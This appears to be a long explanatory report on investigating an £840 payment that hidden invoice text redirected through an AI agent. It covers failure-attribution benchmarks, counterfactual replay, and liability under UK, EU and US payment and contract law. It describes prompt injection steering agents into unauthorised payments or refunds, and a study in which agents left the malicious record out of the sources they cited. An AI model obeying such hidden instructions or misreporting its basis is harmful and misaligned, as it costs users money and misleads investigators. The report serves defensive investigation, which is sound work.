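If the operator gave the final hash, 784, to an outsider on the day of the payment, anyone can now see that the log has changed. Without that outside copy, the operator could recompute all the hashes and present a consistent false log. The toy formula is also easy to cheat, because many other sets of account numbers produce the same final hash. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, it is practically impossible to find a substitute that does so.

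A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. An agent's own explanation cannot fill these gaps, because the model generates it like any other text and may omit or misstate what influenced the payment.

### Asking a model to find the mistake

A trace can have more than 100 steps, so researchers have tried to automate the search. In automated failure attribution, a program (often a language model) receives the record of a failed run and identifies the decisive step. It also identifies the responsible agent, because most of this research uses systems in which several agents share a task.

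The decisive step is usually defined as the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. The invoice agent might select the new bank details and later make the transfer. Correcting either step would have saved the money, but the selection came first, so it is the decisive step under this definition.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule when another part of the system was supposed to catch the error. Under that rule, if the firm also ran a checking agent that overlooked the new account, the decisive step would be the failed check. The choice of rule could therefore shift attention from one supplier's software to another's.

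The first benchmark for finding the step that caused a failure, Who&When, appeared in May 2025 with 184 failed runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best accuracy at naming the step is about 14%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 126 of the runs, three early methods, all simple ways of prompting a model, found the right step 16% to 18% of the time, compared with 19% for random guessing.

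Newer methods do better. Liao and colleagues trace how an error spreads from step to step, then ask a model to choose among up to four candidates. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses a specialised model trained on labelled failures.

| Method and test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, 58 longer Who&When runs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, the other 126 Who&When runs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
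| Chen and colleagues, 220 failures, complete traces | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, the same failures, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, coding, maths and other agent tasks | 81.0% | 63.3% |

The studies used different tests, so their figures cannot be used to rank the methods. On the tasks that Jiang and colleagues used, the general model DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right step only 32.7% of the time, about half as often as the specialised model. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained a specialised system in *ReCast*, using a language model's internal signals. It beat the strongest competing method by 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that choosing a larger general model does not reliably help.

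Better records help identify the step. When Chen and colleagues withheld the agents' inputs and the description of the system, leaving mainly the agents' outputs, accuracy at naming the step fell from 30% to 17%. An investigator who has only the messages an agent sent has similarly limited evidence.

#### Why the scores can mislead

Some benchmarks create failures by inserting an error, so that the correct answer is known. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 such failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. But the wording of an inserted error can apparently give it away. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a simple classifier that counts words found 65.7% of inserted errors, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1%. GPT-4.1 did better than the classifier on errors that had arisen naturally.

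An investigator can also guess the decisive step from its position. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time in their data. In cases where replay could confirm the decisive step, the rule did little better than chance.

A model reading a trace may also attribute a failure to the wrong kind of component. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines 102 failures, 56 of which arose in the software between the language model and the tool. A model acting as judge attributed 97 of the 102 to the language model, so at least 51 of those attributions were wrong. The trace did not show what each piece of software had received. If a faulty program changed an account number after the language model had produced the right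 one, a judge reading the same kind of trace could easily attribute the error to the language model.

### Is a fraudulent payment like an ordinary failure?

Ordinary failures often have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs by agents that served simulated airline and retail customers. They could verify a step after which success was impossible in only 66 runs (11%). Most of the others were omissions, in which the agent stopped early or handed the task to a person while the goal could still be achieved.

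The £840 transfer is more like the 66, because it was a harmful action and a bank transfer is hard to undo. A decisive step should therefore be easier to define in a payment fraud than in most failures that researchers study, though not necessarily easier to find.

None of the accuracy figures above measures success at investigating payment fraud, which also differs from all of these failures. The benchmarks use runs already known to have failed, whereas the invoice agent would have reported the invoice as paid. The correct answer in a benchmark is normally one of the agents' own actions, so a perfect score on the invoice run would identify the step where the agent chose the thief's account. The investigator also needs to find the sentence that influenced that choice. In a fraud, unlike an ordinary mistake, an attacker can try to hide that sentence or make another document look responsible.

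### Correct answers without evidence

*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to a fraud investigation. The study used saved runs of agents working in a simulated bank. For each of 64 actions, such as a transfer to a particular account, two language models acted as investigators. They had to identify which earlier records contained the detail in question, such as the account number, and which of those records the agent had cited as its basis.

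In one case, the agent read a bill containing an account number, sent money to that account, and cited "in-3" as its source. The investigator needs a table that links labels to records to know that "in-3" refers to the bill, even though the bill is the obvious candidate. The researchers sometimes withheld this table. Without it, the correct answer in 28 of the 64 cases was that the evidence was insufficient.

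| Investigator model | Table | Said the evidence was insufficient | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported answers that happened to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Withheld | 2 of 28 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Supplied | 0 of 28 | 24 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Withheld | 7 of 28 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Supplied | 0 of 28 | 21 | 5 | 0 |

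Two of Luna's answers with the table supplied fall outside these categories.

Without the table, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a definite answer in 26 of the 28 cases. The full records later showed that 22 of these answers were right, but they were guesses when the model gave them. In a dispute over money, the other side could reasonably ask for the record that proved the finding, and there would be none. A second opinion would not have exposed the problem in 11 cases, because the two models gave the same correct but unsupported answer.

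A short program that matched text and looked up labels answered all 64 cases correctly, including those where the correct answer was that the evidence was insufficient. An investigator should therefore use ordinary software for such lookups and check a model's other findings against the records.

An agent's stated sources may leave out a record that influenced its action. While testing attacks before the main study, the team recorded four incidents in which an agent took an unauthorised action after reading malicious text. In all four, the agent did not list the malicious record as a basis for that action, although in two it had cited the record earlier. Four incidents are too few to show how often this happens. The main study was also small, with every case drawn from 13 tasks at one imaginary bank.

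### Removing the suspect text and running the agent again

An investigator can use a counterfactual replay to test whether a payment depended on a suspicious sentence in the trace. The investigator restores the agent to an earlier point, changes one thing and lets it continue. Reading the trace alone can show only that the sentence came before the payment.

*CausalArmor* (2026) describes a simple version designed to block injections before an agent acts, though an investigator could make the same calculation afterwards. Let C be everything in the model's context, X one part of it, and Y the action in question. The influence of X on the action is:

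Δ = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives a transfer to the thief a probability of 0.90 with the full context, 0.01 without the hidden sentence, and 0.60 without the user's request. Using natural logarithms, the sentence's influence is log(0.90 / 0.01) = 4.5 and the request's is log(0.90 / 0.60) = 0.4. In the paper's tests, the user's request usually had the most influence in runs without an attack, while a passage from an outsider had the most influence during an attack.

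The investigator learns more by removing only the hidden sentence than by removing the whole invoice, because even a legitimate payment depends on its invoice.

*AgentSentry* (2026) reruns the agent with and without the user's request, and with and without the suspicious passages. If the agent still proposes the transfer without the request, the request probably did not prompt it. If the agent stops proposing the transfer when the passages are removed but the request remains, this suggests that the document prompted it.

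Other methods change an action instead of the text. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step with a corrected version, keeps everything before it and reruns everything after it. Shah's method resamples the agent's decision at one step many times from the same model and records how often the reruns end badly. Resampling an early step also resamples all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision could still have changed the outcome.

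Shah's example is a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden demand for a refund, decides to grant it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The method identifies the decision as the cause, not the tool call that carried it out. So far Shah has checked the method's accuracy only on artificial examples with known causes. The method could also miss a very effective injection. If the hidden demand works every time, each redrawn decision will be the same, and only changing the text will reveal its influence.

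#### Random results and missing model versions

Two runs with the same input may end differently, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. Even with the randomness set to zero, runs on a shared server can differ, because rounding can vary slightly with the number of other requests the server is processing.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable. The replies differed in all four comparisons. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted sample is tiny, and the service may have ignored the seed, but an investigator usually can't control whether a hosted service uses the seed either.

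Saving the agent's surroundings can go wrong too. In another test, Pakhomov and Nijkamp replaced the model with a fixed script and used tools that failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one several times. The copies of each state always agreed with each other, and their hashes matched, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved files did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that as well, every copy matched the original.

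An investigator who compared only the copies would have missed this error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want investigators to rerun the unedited history first and report how closely it matches the original. They found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed. In their test, however, the mismatches did not change the final outcome, so an imperfect replay may still be useful.

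A developer may also have changed or withdrawn the model by the time an investigation begins. Shah treats a change of model as a separate intervention, because the new model may respond differently to the same text. If a newer version ignores the hidden sentence, that is weak evidence of what the old version did. The operator could avoid this problem by running a downloaded model and keeping a copy, but most firms that rent a model have no copy.

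Yun and colleagues had one case suitable for testing whether removing the malicious record would prevent the incident. The incident did not recur in two runs without the record, but it did not recur in two runs with the record left in place either, so the test could not show whether the record mattered.

### Investigating the £840 invoice

For a useful replay, the investigator would need:

- the original email and invoice, with the text that the agent's software extracted, including any hidden text;
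- the model's full input at each step, including the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions and any memories the software retrieved;
- the exact model version, its settings and any random seed;
- every tool call as the model wrote it and as the tool and the bank received it, with the results in order;
- a table linking the agent's internal labels to the records they refer to;
- the firm's payment limits and supplier details as they stood that day.

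The bank's record of the transfer should match the call in the log. If the account numbers differ, the investigator should examine the software between the model and the bank before blaming the model.

The reruns should use a simulated payment tool, so that no more money leaves the firm.

| What the investigator changes | What the result could show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether the replay reproduces the theft at all |
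| Removes the hidden sentence | Whether the payment depended on it |
| Replaces the sentence with harmless text of the same length | Whether its content mattered, or just the presence of extra text |
| Removes retrieved memories but keeps the sentence | Whether a stored instruction was also necessary |
| Removes both the sentence and the memories | Whether either one would have been enough |

The last run covers the case of the two accomplices, in which the thief's account appears in both places and removing it from only one might change nothing.

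The investigator would have to repeat each run many times. If the agent paid the thief in 60 of 100 unchanged runs and in none of 100 without the hidden sentence, the sentence clearly made the theft more likely. Three payments against none would be weak evidence. If the sentence had no effect, there would still be about one chance in eight that all three payments fell among the unchanged runs:

(100 × 99 × 98) / (200 × 199 × 198) ≈ 0.12

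Such a low rate is plausible because a resistant model may follow a particular hidden sentence only occasionally. With 1,000 runs of each kind, 30 payments in one set and none in the other would be convincing.

To find out whether a list of approved payees would have stopped the transfer, the investigator can compare the account number in the log with the firm's list. This doesn't require a rerun.

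Even a very clear result would not identify the person who wrote the sentence or settle who was responsible for the loss.

A replay also cannot expose factual deception. If the invoice had simply stated that the supplier had changed banks, the agent would probably pay the usual account in a replay without that statement, whether or not the statement was true.

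## Does the customer, the bank or the merchant bear the loss?

The firm's bank could accept an investigator's proof that the hidden sentence redirected the £840 and still refuse a refund, because the firm's rights against the bank depend mainly on whether the firm authorised the payment.

The balance of a bank account is a debt that the bank owes the customer, and the bank may reduce the debt when the customer tells it to pay somebody. If the bank pays without an instruction, it has spent its own money and must restore the balance, but if the customer gave the instruction, the bank has done its job, even when the payee is a thief. The UK Supreme Court applied this principle in *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), in which fraudsters had persuaded a customer to send £700,000 abroad. The court held that a bank must generally carry out a customer's clear instruction.

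In most frauds, the payment is clearly either unauthorised, as when a thief uses a stolen password, or authorised, as when a victim believes a thief's story and pays. A payment by a hijacked agent fits neither category well, because the firm gave the agent real credentials and permission to pay invoices but never agreed to pay the fraudster. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor quoted by Colliander (2026) in *Bankerna*, observes that consumers approve goals and not every click.

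### The £840 invoice in the United Kingdom

Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can consent in advance, so the £840 payment could still be authorised even though the firm did not approve it separately. The bank would argue that the firm consented when it set up the agent. The firm would reply that it had agreed only to pay its suppliers, and that this did not include following the instructions of anyone who wrote an invoice.

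RUSI considers the rules unclear on whether a customer consents only to the agent paying existing suppliers at verified bank details, or also to it choosing other recipients. A firm's settings for its agent could therefore become evidence of what it consented to. A list of approved payees would suggest that the firm never consented to paying anyone else, even if faulty software failed to enforce the list. A firm that had set only a £1,000 limit would have a weaker case that it had not consented to a payment.

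If the payment was unauthorised, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The customer has up to 13 months to report it. The bank must show more than that the correct password was used, because valid credentials do not necessarily prove consent. But a customer who was grossly negligent with those credentials can lose the refund. A bank whose terms forbid customers to share a login might argue that a firm was grossly negligent if it gave its login to an agent.

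If the payment was authorised, the firm could claim under the reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a victim is tricked into sending a bank transfer. The scheme began in October 2024 with a limit of £85,000 per claim. It covers consumers, small charities and microenterprises (businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million). The customer's bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, except from vulnerable customers, and it recovers half of the refund from the bank that received the money. If the firm's bank deducted the full £100 from the £840 invoice, the firm would get £740 and each bank would pay £370.

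The scheme applies when a fraudster uses dishonest conduct to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into paying an unintended recipient. The fraudster was dishonest, and the firm did not intend to pay that account, but the hidden text deceived only the agent. The firm could argue that a business can be deceived only through whoever acts for it, so if deceiving a bookkeeper counts, deceiving an agent that does the bookkeeper's job should count too. The bank could answer that a bookkeeper is a person, and that the scheme is meant to protect people from manipulation.

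British banks usually check whether the payee's name matches the account number, so an agent that entered the supplier's name with the thief's account number would probably have triggered a warning. A bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who ignored such a warning through gross negligence, but it is unclear whether a warning that only software received counts as a warning to the customer.

| How the dispute is decided | Firm's loss |
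|---|---|
| Unauthorised, and the firm took reasonable care of its credentials | £0, or at most £35 if the thief's use of the agent counts as misuse of the firm's credentials |
| Unauthorised, but the firm was grossly negligent with its credentials | £840 |
| Authorised, and deceiving the agent counts as deceiving the firm | £0 to £100 |
| Authorised, but the firm was grossly negligent about a warning | £840 |
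| Authorised, and deceiving the agent does not count | £840 |

RUSI is concerned about the case in the last row, where the payment may qualify for neither kind of protection because it is too authorised for one and has too little human involvement for the other. A microenterprise can take such a dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service without going to court, so an ombudsman may have to answer these questions before a judge does.

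The result could change if the fraudster had printed the new bank details visibly, with a false explanation. The firm would find it harder to deny consent, since the agent used its authority in the intended way and was wrong about a fact. But the owner might also have read the explanation and believed it, and the firm could then show that the fraudster had deceived a person. That is much closer to what the reimbursement scheme covers, and the firm could not show it if only software could see the text.

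### The same invoice in the European Union

The EU's current rules come from its second Payment Services Directive, which the British regulations originally implemented. They use the same test of consent and also require prompt refunds of unauthorised payments. Customers may have to bear up to €50 if somebody used a lost or stolen card or password, and the whole loss if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. EU law does not give customers a general right to a refund when a fraudster tricks them into authorising a transfer, so an EU firm in the same position as the £840 firm would depend more on proving that the payment was unauthorised.

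The directive does cover one kind of software that pays on a customer's behalf, the licensed payment initiation service, which can start a transfer from a customer's account through a connection the bank provides. If an unauthorised payment goes through such a service, the customer's bank must refund the customer first and can then recover the money from the service if the service was liable, so the customer does not have to work out whose system failed. Logging in with the customer's password does not make an agent a licensed service.

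EU negotiators agreed on a replacement, the Payment Services Regulation, in November 2025, but banks will not have to apply its rules until after a long transition period. The agreement would require a refund when a fraudster impersonates the customer's bank. That would not help with the invoice, because the fraudster impersonated a supplier. Another rule could help, because in the European Parliament's description of the deal, a payment that a fraudster initiates or changes counts as unauthorised. A firm could argue that the hidden text changed the payment by replacing the payee, but the bank could argue that the agent made the change before any payment existed.

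### A household bill in the United States

For a comparable American case, suppose that a customer's agent pays household bills from a personal checking account, and hidden text in a fake plumbing invoice makes it send $840 to a thief. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, contains the federal rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts.

Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. If the consumer gave that person the card, code or other means of access, the person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make them.

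The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation applies this exception even when the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed. 송 (2026) notes in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, a Korean account of the American debate, that the interpretation's examples are a family member and a co-worker. The interpretation does not mention AI agents, and Colliander reports that neither regulators nor courts have decided whether an agent counts as such a person.

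Much of the uncertainty comes from the word "person", which in Regulation E means a human being or an organisation. Software is neither, so one of three other parties must have initiated the transfer.

| Who initiated the $840 transfer? | Is it unauthorised? | Customer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| The customer, using the agent as a tool | No | $840 |
| The company that provides the agent, to which the customer gave access | No, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | $840 |
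| The thief, by using the hidden text to control the agent | Probably yes | $0 to $50 if the customer reports it promptly |

The bank would prefer either of the first two answers. The third has some support in the official interpretation, which treats a transfer as unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access from the consumer by fraud or robbery. But the thief who wrote the fake invoice never obtained the password, and instead controlled an agent that already had it. A customer whose agent overspent without outside interference would have a much weaker case, because there would be nobody else to name as the initiator.

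The customer's share of an unauthorised loss depends on how quickly they report it. Suppose instead that a thief steals the password, and that the customer soon learns of the theft. The thief takes $300 within two business days and another $540 later in the week. A customer who reports the theft within two business days loses no more than $50. One who waits until the following week loses the smaller of $500 and:

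$50 + $540 = $590

The customer therefore loses $500 if the bank can show that an earlier report would have prevented the later transfers. A customer who takes more than 60 days to report an unauthorised transfer on a statement can face unlimited liability for transfers made after that point. With the fake invoice, nobody lost or stole a password, so a customer who reported the transfer within the 60 days might owe nothing.

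These limits protect only consumer accounts. For transfers from business accounts, American state law generally lets a bank pass the loss to the customer if both had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith. If the small firm were American and its agent had logged in correctly, the firm would have trouble recovering its money from the bank.

In January, before the large banks changed their terms, Lande (2026), a lawyer at an American firm, worried that the law might favour the customer too much. Lande argued in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could dramatically increase banks' liability. The paper's subtitle, "The AI Bought That, Not Me!", is the defence a customer might use.

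### What banks wrote into their terms

According to Revell, the banks that warned in September about exposed card details also cautioned that shopping agents could outpace consumer protections and industry standards. Over the next two months, several American banks used their own terms to make customers bear the resulting losses.

| Bank | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 27 October 2026 | Third parties may not log in with a customer's details; a customer who lets an outside AI in anyway bears all losses |
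| PNC | 18 November 2026 | The bank is not responsible for what an outside agent does with access the customer gave it |
| Citi | Mid-November 2026 | The customer authorises everything the agent does, and everything done by anyone who obtains the login from it |
| Citizens | Mid-November 2026, by email | The customer is responsible for everything an AI assistant does |
| Wells Fargo | 24 November 2026 | The customer authorises the agent's transactions and must keep proof of having withdrawn its access |
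| Truist | 14 January 2027 | The bank has approved no agents, but may treat an agent's instructions as the customer's |

Wells Fargo's notice to customers, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), says that requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself is stricter, according to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), which quotes it as saying that an agent's transactions "are deemed to have been initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank does not review what agents do, and Faisal reports that the rule applies even if somebody has manipulated an agent's inputs, as in a prompt injection. Under that wording, the customer with the fake plumber's invoice would bear the $840 loss.

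Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026), in the version in force from May, already made customers responsible for transactions by people they had appointed to use their accounts, "including those you did not want or intend". That version described these representatives as persons, and the November terms apply much the same rule to software. However, a person who receives a strange invoice can phone the customer to check it, while an agent might not.

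Under the proof requirement, a customer must withdraw an agent's access in time, keep evidence of having done so and show it to the bank on request. American Banker, cited by Colliander, found no earlier case of a bank linking liability to such proof. A Wells Fargo spokesperson explained that customers can give and withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank may not see it. The compliance consultant Elaine Duffus asked what would happen if a customer could prove that the agent had received an order to stop but carried on.

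If an agent leaks a customer's login, Citi's terms treat anything the recipient does with it as authorised by the customer. 송 reports that the bank also disclaims any duty to check whether an agent's actions match the customer's instructions, except where the law provides otherwise. A Citi spokesperson described the change as a clarification that customers are responsible for activity through agents they give access to. The extra liability does not apply to agents that Citi provides.

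Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* bars customers from using an agent except through a connection the bank has approved, and it has approved none. If a customer lets an agent in anyway, liability shifts to the customer: Truist may treat the agent's instructions as authorised until the customer changes the login details or tells the bank the agent is no longer authorised. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi had also told the *Financial Times* it did not let outside agents log in or make transactions. Citi's November terms still assign the loss if one does.

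Banks have reasons beyond fraud to keep agents out. Albu reports that American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest, which would benefit many customers but cost banks money. That makes the banks' decision to restrict agents less surprising, though their concern about liability may still be valid. Bank of America told CNBC that it would limit agents' access until it had worked out who was ultimately liable for the payments agents authorise, and that a person should approve money leaving an account.

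Some people in banking and law enforcement would place the loss on the companies that supply the agents. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, argued that AI developers should bear responsibility for accidents with customers' money. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), an enforcement attorney from New York took a similar view at a banking conference in November, at least for cases where the software exceeds its instructions. The current bank terms still leave it to the customer to pursue the developer.

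### Can a bank's terms override the law?

A contract cannot waive the rights that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act gives American consumers. The Act also requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, and the official interpretation of Regulation E does not let a bank increase a customer's liability because the customer was careless. Wells Fargo, Citi, JPMorgan Chase and Truist make their terms subject to applicable law.

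The terms may therefore matter less than they appear to. If an agent's payment falls within the exception for people given access, the customer already bears the loss under Regulation E, and the terms mostly repeat that rule. If the payment is unauthorised, the bank's terms cannot make it authorised.

Citi's rule on leaked logins looks the most vulnerable to a challenge. Suppose a hacker steals a customer's password from an agent's provider and empties the account. The customer gave the password to the provider, not to the hacker. Regulation E would normally protect a customer whose password was stolen, and it is hard to see why that protection should disappear because the hacker stole it from the provider. Wells Fargo's demand for proof is also open to question. Regulation E requires the customer to notify the bank that somebody's authority has ended, but not to keep evidence of what they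 told that person.

The terms can still discourage customers from complaining, because they say that every transaction by an agent is authorised. Business customers are at greater risk, because the clause about applicable law preserves only the protections customers already have, and Regulation E gives businesses none. Faisal quotes Wells Fargo's statement that its liability rules for unauthorised transfers "do not apply to business accounts".

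Courts may also take a long time to test the terms. The May version of Wells Fargo's agreement requires binding arbitration for most disputes and bars class actions. Arbitrators' decisions do not bind later courts, and few customers would pay a lawyer on their own to recover $840. Still, Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services attorneys expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and perhaps lead to litigation.

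Regulators can act without waiting for a customer to sue. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were examining banks' policies on liability for agents. The next day, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was looking into whether major banks were unfairly shifting those losses to customers. Such an inquiry could succeed even if the terms only repeat Regulation E, for instance if a bank had misled customers about their remaining rights.

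### Card disputes and the merchant

If the agent had paid by card, the customer might not need to prove that the payment was unauthorised, because the customer can also claim a chargeback for missing or misdescribed goods. Against a fake shop, this is a better argument than lack of authorisation, since an agent that buys boots from a copy of a closed retailer's website has probably done what its user asked.

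When a seller does not deliver goods as agreed, American law gives stronger rights to credit card users than to debit card users. Regulation Z lets credit card users dispute the charge, normally by writing to the card issuer within 60 days of the statement. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, has no equivalent right, so debit card users depend on the card network's chargeback rules and their bank's policies. In the UK, a credit card company shares the seller's liability for an item costing more than £100 and up to £30,000.

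Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but it defines authority more broadly than Regulation E does. It includes apparent authority, which exists when the cardholder's behaviour makes it reasonable for others to believe that somebody may use the card. A customer who stores a card with an agent may have created that impression. Under the official interpretation, a cardholder is liable when someone they gave the card to exceeds their permission, but a transaction that somebody initiates through fraud is unauthorised. A payment by a hijacked agent could fit both descriptions.

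A successful complaint moves the loss away from the customer, often to the merchant.

| What happened | Likely complaint | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A fake shop takes the money and sends nothing | Goods not received | The fake shop, or its bank if the shop has disappeared |
| A thief buys from an honest shop with a stolen card, using an agent | Unauthorised use | The shop, or the card issuer if it had verified the buyer's identity |
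| An agent told not to buy orders a shirt from an honest shop | Unauthorised use | The customer, unless the issuer accepts the complaint; then perhaps the shop |
| A false claim leads the agent to choose a more expensive product, which arrives as described | Misleading sale | The customer, unless the agent's records preserve the claim |

The shirt dispute is awkward for the shop because it sent what the agent ordered. The average agent order in Forter's data is $218. If the goods in such an order cost the shop $150 and the bank charges $20 to handle the dispute, the shop loses $170 when the customer wins and keeps the goods. The shop makes $68 on each successful order of this kind, before its other costs, so it needs two and a half of them to recover the loss.

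Merchants also have to worry about customers who regret a purchase and falsely blame the agent. A merchant usually defends itself by showing that the order came from the same device or internet address as the customer's earlier, undisputed orders. If the agent runs on its provider's servers, the device and address may be the provider's and reveal little about the customer.

An approval record such as ChatGPT Wallet's, or a signed mandate, would help an honest shop defeat such a complaint, but a dishonest seller could also use it against a customer whose agent acted on a false claim.

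## Who can be sued or prosecuted for what an agent did?

If the bank refuses to refund the £840, the firm may look for somebody else to sue. It cannot sue the agent, which owns nothing and cannot bear legal responsibility under existing US law, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out. A court has to connect the agent's actions to a person or a company, which judges do fairly readily in contract disputes. Claims for compensation are harder when the victim has lost only money, and a prosecutor usually has to show that someone meant to do wrong or knowingly took the risk.

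### Do an agent's contracts bind its user?

American contract law treats an AI agent more like a tool than like an "agent" in the legal sense, which normally means a person or company that acts for somebody else and owes them duties. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999. Section 14 allows two programs to form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. Under the official commentary, whoever uses such a tool is generally responsible for the results. So if a shopper's AI agent orders boots, the shopper is probably bound by the purchase.

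Courts usually judge an agreement by what each side could reasonably understand from the other's conduct. If a user tells an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway, the user may still be held to the purchase because the shop saw only a normal order.

Section 10 of UETA lets individuals undo some mistakes they make while dealing with somebody else's program. For example, if a shopper types 10 instead of 1 and the shop's software gives no chance to correct it, the shopper can cancel by promptly telling the shop and returning the goods unused. But if the shopper's own agent orders 10 instead of 1, no individual made an error at the checkout, so the shopper must rely on the general law of mistake.

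Another part of section 10 may be more useful. If both sides agreed to use a procedure for detecting errors but only one followed it, the side that did can escape an error that the other would have caught by following it. A shop that agreed to check AP2 mandates but skipped the check might lose an order this way.

A company can't easily deny responsibility for its software either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada denied liability for the chatbot's answer. A tribunal in British Columbia read this as an argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected it and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. He won on negligent misrepresentation, not breach of contract. The decision does not bind other courts, but a merchant whose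 AI sales agent invented a discount would probably face the same reasoning.

Attribution can also help the user. A buyer can usually cancel a contract if the seller's false statement led them to make it. In a Selection Whisper attack, only the agent reads the false claim. If the agent's order counts as the user's order, the agent's reliance on the claim should count as the user's reliance too.

### Whose knowledge counts?

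Some contract disputes depend on what a party knew. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a case about two companies whose programs had traded with each other while nobody was watching.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 used software to trade on it. In April 2017 an oversight by Quoine cut off the exchange's supply of outside prices, and most offers disappeared. B2C2's program fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software then closed two customers' positions by buying about 309 ether at roughly that price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

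A contract can fail if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew it. The majority held that, when a program always gives the same output for the same input, what matters is what the programmer knew at any time from writing the program until the trade. B2C2's programmer had set the price in case market data failed. The judges found that he had not expected anyone to accept it by mistake, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the error obvious.

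The majority's test is hard to apply to a language model because nobody wrote the rule by which it decides. Suppose a shop's agent offers £300 boots for £3 by mistake, and a buyer's agent orders 100 pairs. The model developer's staff have never heard of the shop, the operator wrote only general instructions, and the user asked for cheap boots. A court that considers only what these people expected will find that none of them knew of the mistake, and the buyer may keep the £3 price however obvious the error was.

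The execution trace of the buyer's agent might contain the words "this price is probably a mistake". A judge could treat that as the buyer's knowledge, but no person would have read it, and a model's written reasons may not be why it placed the order. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence.

The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) contains an optional rule that does not depend on the programmer's state of mind. When an automated system does something its user could not reasonably have expected, the other party cannot rely on that action if they knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. The shop would have a good case under this rule, because a reasonable buyer would notice a 99% discount. However, the rule has legal force only in countries that adopt it.

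### Compensation for the £840

A firm that rents its agent from another company can try to recover the money from that company or from the businesses that supplied the agent's parts.

| Defendant | What the firm would have to prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, if it is a separate company | It broke its contract or failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the payment | Contract terms that cap damages |
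| Maker of the agent's software | The software was defective or carelessly designed, for instance because it could not restrict payees | Licence terms, or the lack of any contract |
| Model developer | It owed the firm a duty of care, and careless training, testing or warnings caused the payment | Usually no contract with the firm, and a purely financial loss |

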